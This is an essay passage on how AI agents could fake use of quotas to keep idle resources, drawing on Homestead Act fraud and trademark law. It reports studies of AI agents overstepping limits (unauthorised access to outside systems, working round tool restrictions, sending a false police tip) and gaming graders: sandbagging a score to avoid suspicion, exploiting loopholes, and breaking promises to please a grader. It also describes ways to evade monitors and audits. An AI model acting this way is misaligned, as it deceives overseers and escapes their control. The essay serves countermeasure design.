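In the traditional account, ranchers and timber companies paid people, whom historians call dummy entrymen, to swear this falsely, register a claim and sign the land over once they had title. The Act also let a claimant buy the land for $1.25 an acre after six months, so a company didn't have to keep its dummy on the claim for five years. Other stories describe how claimants got around the requirement to have a house. One supposedly swore to a "12 by 14" dwelling that measured twelve inches by fourteen. Others wheeled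 the same cabin from claim to claim so that witnesses could truthfully say they had seen a house on each.

These stories show how the fraud worked but not how common it was. For much of the twentieth century, historians assumed it was very common. Fred Shannon, one of the best known, examined the Act in 1936 and "found little of value" in it, according to a 1968 article quoted in *Revisiting an Origin Story* (Cleveland Review of Books, 2019). A commentator for Prairie Public (2018), a North Dakota broadcaster, recalled learning at college that successful homesteaders had generally survived by "gaming the process".

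The historians Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo challenged this view in their 2017 book *Homesteading the Plains*. They argue that it rests partly on claims that scholars repeated because everyone "knows" them to be true (excerpted in Far Outliers, *Recent Historiography of Homesteading*, 2023). They studied ten townships in late nineteenth-century Dawes and Custer counties, Nebraska. Their highest estimate is that claimants may have gained 8.5% of the completed homesteads there by fraud, and their other plausible estimates are about half that (Far Outliers, *Calculating Homestead Fraud Rates*, 2023).

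The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Earlier historians concluded from the overworked clerks and tiny force of field investigators that fraud must have been everywhere. Edwards and his co-authors reply that neighbours did much of the policing, as Far Outliers' *Homesteader Community Building* reports. Neighbours could tell whether anyone lived in a cabin, which a clerk in a distant office couldn't. After 1879, every homesteader had to name four local residents who could testify that the claim was genuine, according to a conference abstract from the American Historical Association (2019).

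The new estimate is better evidence of the fraud rate than weak enforcement is, but ten townships are too few to establish the rate for the whole West. Fraud may have been more common where the land had valuable timber. The witnesses also weren't entirely independent. Many were homesteaders who needed witnesses themselves, so neighbours could have sworn falsely for each other.

Nominees would be much easier for an AI agent to arrange. A dummy entryman wanted payment, and because he held the legal title, he could refuse to hand over the land. Running a copy of an agent takes only some computing time, and the copy will usually share the original's goal. It also has no neighbours to notice what it holds, unless its provider lets other users see its holdings.

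### When sham use pays

A holder gains by faking use when

v > s + qL

A holder gains by faking use if v > s + qL, where v is the value of keeping the holding for another period, s is the cost of the sham, q is the chance that someone detects it, and L is what the holder loses if that happens. To deter the sham, q has to exceed (v − s)/L. Suppose a quota is worth $100 a month to its holder, faking use costs $2, and getting caught costs $1,000. The provider then has to make the chance of detection higher than 9.8%.

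| Situation | v | s | L | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuable quota, cheap sham | $100 | $2 | $1,000 | 9.8% |
| Valuable quota, expensive sham | $100 | $90 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Valuable quota, small penalty | $100 | $2 | $100 | 98% |
| Minor login, sham by hand | $1 | $2 | $10 | None, because the sham costs more than the login is worth |
| Minor login, sham by an agent | $1 | $0.02 | $10 | 9.8% |

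The third row shows why taking back the idle holding is not enough to deter faked use. A holder who would lose the quota anyway risks very little by faking use first. US trademark audits have roughly this problem, since an owner who claims to use a mark on too many products and gets caught usually loses the registration only for the products where it can't prove use. The penalty also has to fall on whoever decided to fake the use. If a team lead tells an agent to keep the processors busy, cutting the agent's quota may not deter the team lead.

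AI could make many kinds of fake use cheaper. An agent can write a progress report, build a website or schedule a meaningless job in minutes. This matters most where the cost of faking use was the deterrent. Nobody would spend $2 of staff time to keep a login worth $1, so a company wouldn't have to check for that. If an agent can fake the use for 2 cents, a company with 10,000 such logins has to start checking them.

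Detection may also become easier, because almost everything an agent does passes through computers that can record it. These records can be reviewed on a scale that no land office could have managed for its claims. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after some of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and nothing else as serious.

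But logs are useful only if someone searches them properly. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about a real murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew until Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If faked use went unnoticed for the same period, an agent would have passed two monthly checks. The provider could still impose a penalty afterwards if it had kept the logs, so it should keep them for much longer than the use-test period.

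An agent might also adjust its behaviour to avoid suspicion. In one test that Anthropic reported, a Claude Mythos model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If agents did this under a use rule, q would be lower than an estimate based on the number of audits.

### Gaps in the wording

A use test has to define use in words, and some models will choose whichever reading suits their goals. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of their possessions as they could while complying with a user. The user then asked for "some" of them, such as some gold rings. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials, and tended to do so even when it had 10,000. In a separate question, it always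 recognised that the user wanted more than one, so it hadn't misunderstood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but the Qwen models usually gave more.

The researchers also wrote rules for a card game in the form "A and B or C", which has two possible readings. They then swapped the payoffs to see whether a model would change its reading. Several of the stronger models did, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often of the three commercial models, though far from always. A similar experiment with tax rules is harder to interpret because many models predicted that the government would want the taxpayer to pay less, so the rules may not have presented them with a conflict.

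The larger models followed the card game's rules more than 90% of the time when only one reading was possible. Clear wording would therefore probably prevent some evasion of a use rule, but an agent could still pass a clear test by using a resource just enough to keep it. The models' instructions to keep as much as possible also gave them a reason to exploit the ambiguity. A principal who tells an agent not to lose any quota would give it the same incentive.

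Tax law is a harder test because the rules are long and specialists have already looked for the gaps. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes Shelter Check, a collection of 36 known American tax schemes. Each took an expert at least nine hours to prepare. Twenty-one work by clever use of the legal text, and the rest delay the tax or shift income to someone who pays less.

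The models were mediocre overall, although OpenAI's o1-preview produced a scheme that appears new and workable. They were too ready to approve bad schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes to ensure that the scheme would fail. OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 of the altered schemes potentially viable, Claude 4 approved 20 and Gemini 2.5 approved 14. An AI auditor with this weakness would accept some shams as real use. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and newer ones may be better at inventing schemes and at rejecting them.

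Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a viable tax scheme, which has enough legal support to avoid penalties, from a correct one, which would survive in court. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit. In the sham-use condition, these taxpayers rely on a low q, and a viable argument also reduces L.

Shelter Check is meant to help governments find tax schemes "before tax accountants and lawyers do" (*OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, 2023). *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that searches tax rules translated into computer code. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives models real regulations as they stood before an amendment and checks whether the models find the loophole that the amendment closed. A company could similarly have models search for loopholes in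 a draft use rule before any agent has to follow it.

The same search could also help an agent that wanted to resist control. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) suggests that an advanced AI system could collect flaws in the law and save them until disruption would help it most. It does not report a case of an AI doing this. Such a collection would itself be an idle reserve, but no use-it-or-lose-it rule could recover it, because nobody can take back knowledge.

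### Pleasing the grader

A reviewer who applies a use test is much like a grader in AI training, the automated process that scores a model's answers. A model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

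The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders preferred that the task be finished. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

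| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an OpenAI model with a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the copy.

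An agent like the later version of o3 would probably run pointless jobs if it believed the provider counted only processor hours. It might also return idle quota willingly if it believed reviewers rewarded that, since that version of o3 usually kept its promise when it thought the grader valued honesty. But the agent would then behave well only while it believed someone was grading it. These results come from unfinished models that researchers had deliberately given false beliefs, so they don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

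### Working round restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases closer to ordinary work, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got past limits on their own tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the security incidents and says they had minimal effect outside the company.

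According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of this behaviour as "persistence", where a model that can't complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The risk is probably greatest just after a cut leaves an agent with too few resources to finish its work, as with the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

The Philadelphia tip shows that an agent can do something its principal plainly wouldn't want without breaking any rule on a list of forbidden actions. Claude had to invent a task for a randomly chosen web page and carry it out, and the page had a form asking for information. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company.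 Claude gained nothing by sending the tip, so the case is not evidence of hoarding.

An agent can repeatedly attempt a blocked action without trying to evade the rule. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on computers with tight security settings, and 675 of 2,051 trials under those settings included at least one blocked action. In trials with blocks on outside network access, agents ran into them 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for blocks on administrator powers in trials that had any. An agent that tries the same forbidden connection ten times may just be slow to give up, and the system still blocked those attempts.

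There is also evidence that agents often stop. In *Instrumental Choices*, for example, GPT-5.5 reported a blocked task instead of taking the shortcut. Even in Anthropic's security incidents, the models sometimes tried to end the task, and Anthropic says they never tried to hide what they had done. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of getting round restrictions at under 0.01% of responses. That is very low, but it could still mean up to 100 cases per million responses, and it includes only cases the monitoring caught.

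### Training agents to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. It concerns agents that can do "anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as an expert could. An agent designed this way would refuse to fake evidence of use even if its principal told it to, which would help with the problem of the team lead.

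Whether a law-following agent would also refuse token use depends on what the law says. If a rule requires only 500 processor hours, an agent can obey its wording by wasting 500 hours. If the rule excludes use "made merely to reserve a right", as US trademark law does, wasting those hours to meet the requirement would break it. Legislators who want law-following agents to respect a use rule's purpose should write that purpose into the rule. Company policies are not laws, so developers would have to train agents to follow an employer's use rule as they would a law.

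*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical limits of the proposal. The experiments on o3 suggest that a model that obeys the law because it thinks graders reward obedience will look the same in tests as one that would obey anyway. Training may greatly reduce evasion, but a provider can't rely on it as the only protection.

### Countermeasures from the law

The trademark courts' purpose test applies well to AI agents. Agents may leave better evidence of purpose than companies do, since many write out their reasoning before they act. An agent's note that it was running a job only to keep its quota would be as damaging as Procter & Gamble's legal memorandum. A record without such a note is weaker evidence of a legitimate purpose, because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, models can act on beliefs about a grader without stating them. They cite tests on Claude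 Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of grading that the model never mentioned in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

Counting an agent's copies and helpers together would deal with most nominees. The record of disuse should also follow the principal, so that closing one account and opening another doesn't restart the period of disuse. This works only if the provider knows who the principal is. An agent that paid a stranger to open an account would be using a dummy entryman, and the provider would have to trace the payment or notice that both accounts were doing the same work.

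Random audits are useful because an agent can't prepare for a particular one. In the first example above, a provider would have to detect just under a tenth of all shams each month. If its reviewers recognise only half of the shams they examine, they must examine 19.6% of the holdings. A larger penalty would allow fewer audits, but with a 1% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $9,800 for a quota worth $100, which would be very harsh on an honest holder whom a reviewer misjudged. A practical scheme would probably combine random and targeted audits and have a human review the case before imposing a large penalty.

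Rivals can do some of this checking for free. A team waiting for processors has good reason to notice that another team's jobs are pointless, much as homesteaders noticed an empty cabin. The provider would have to publish who holds what and let other users challenge those holdings, a right that the small carrier VTel lacked when it objected to EchoStar's extension. But agents could easily file thousands of weak challenges, either to win quota or to keep a competitor busy answering them. The provider could ask for evidence with each challenge, as the trademark office does, and charge a small deposit that it refunds if the challenge succeeds.

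None of these measures deals well with extensions, because an agent that asks for more time is following the rules. The FCC granted most of the requests that GAO examined, and each applicant had to pay someone to prepare the case. An agent could make a competent case for every holding, every month. A provider could limit each holding to one extension and charge for the extra time. It could also leave the decision to someone who has other users waiting for the same processors.
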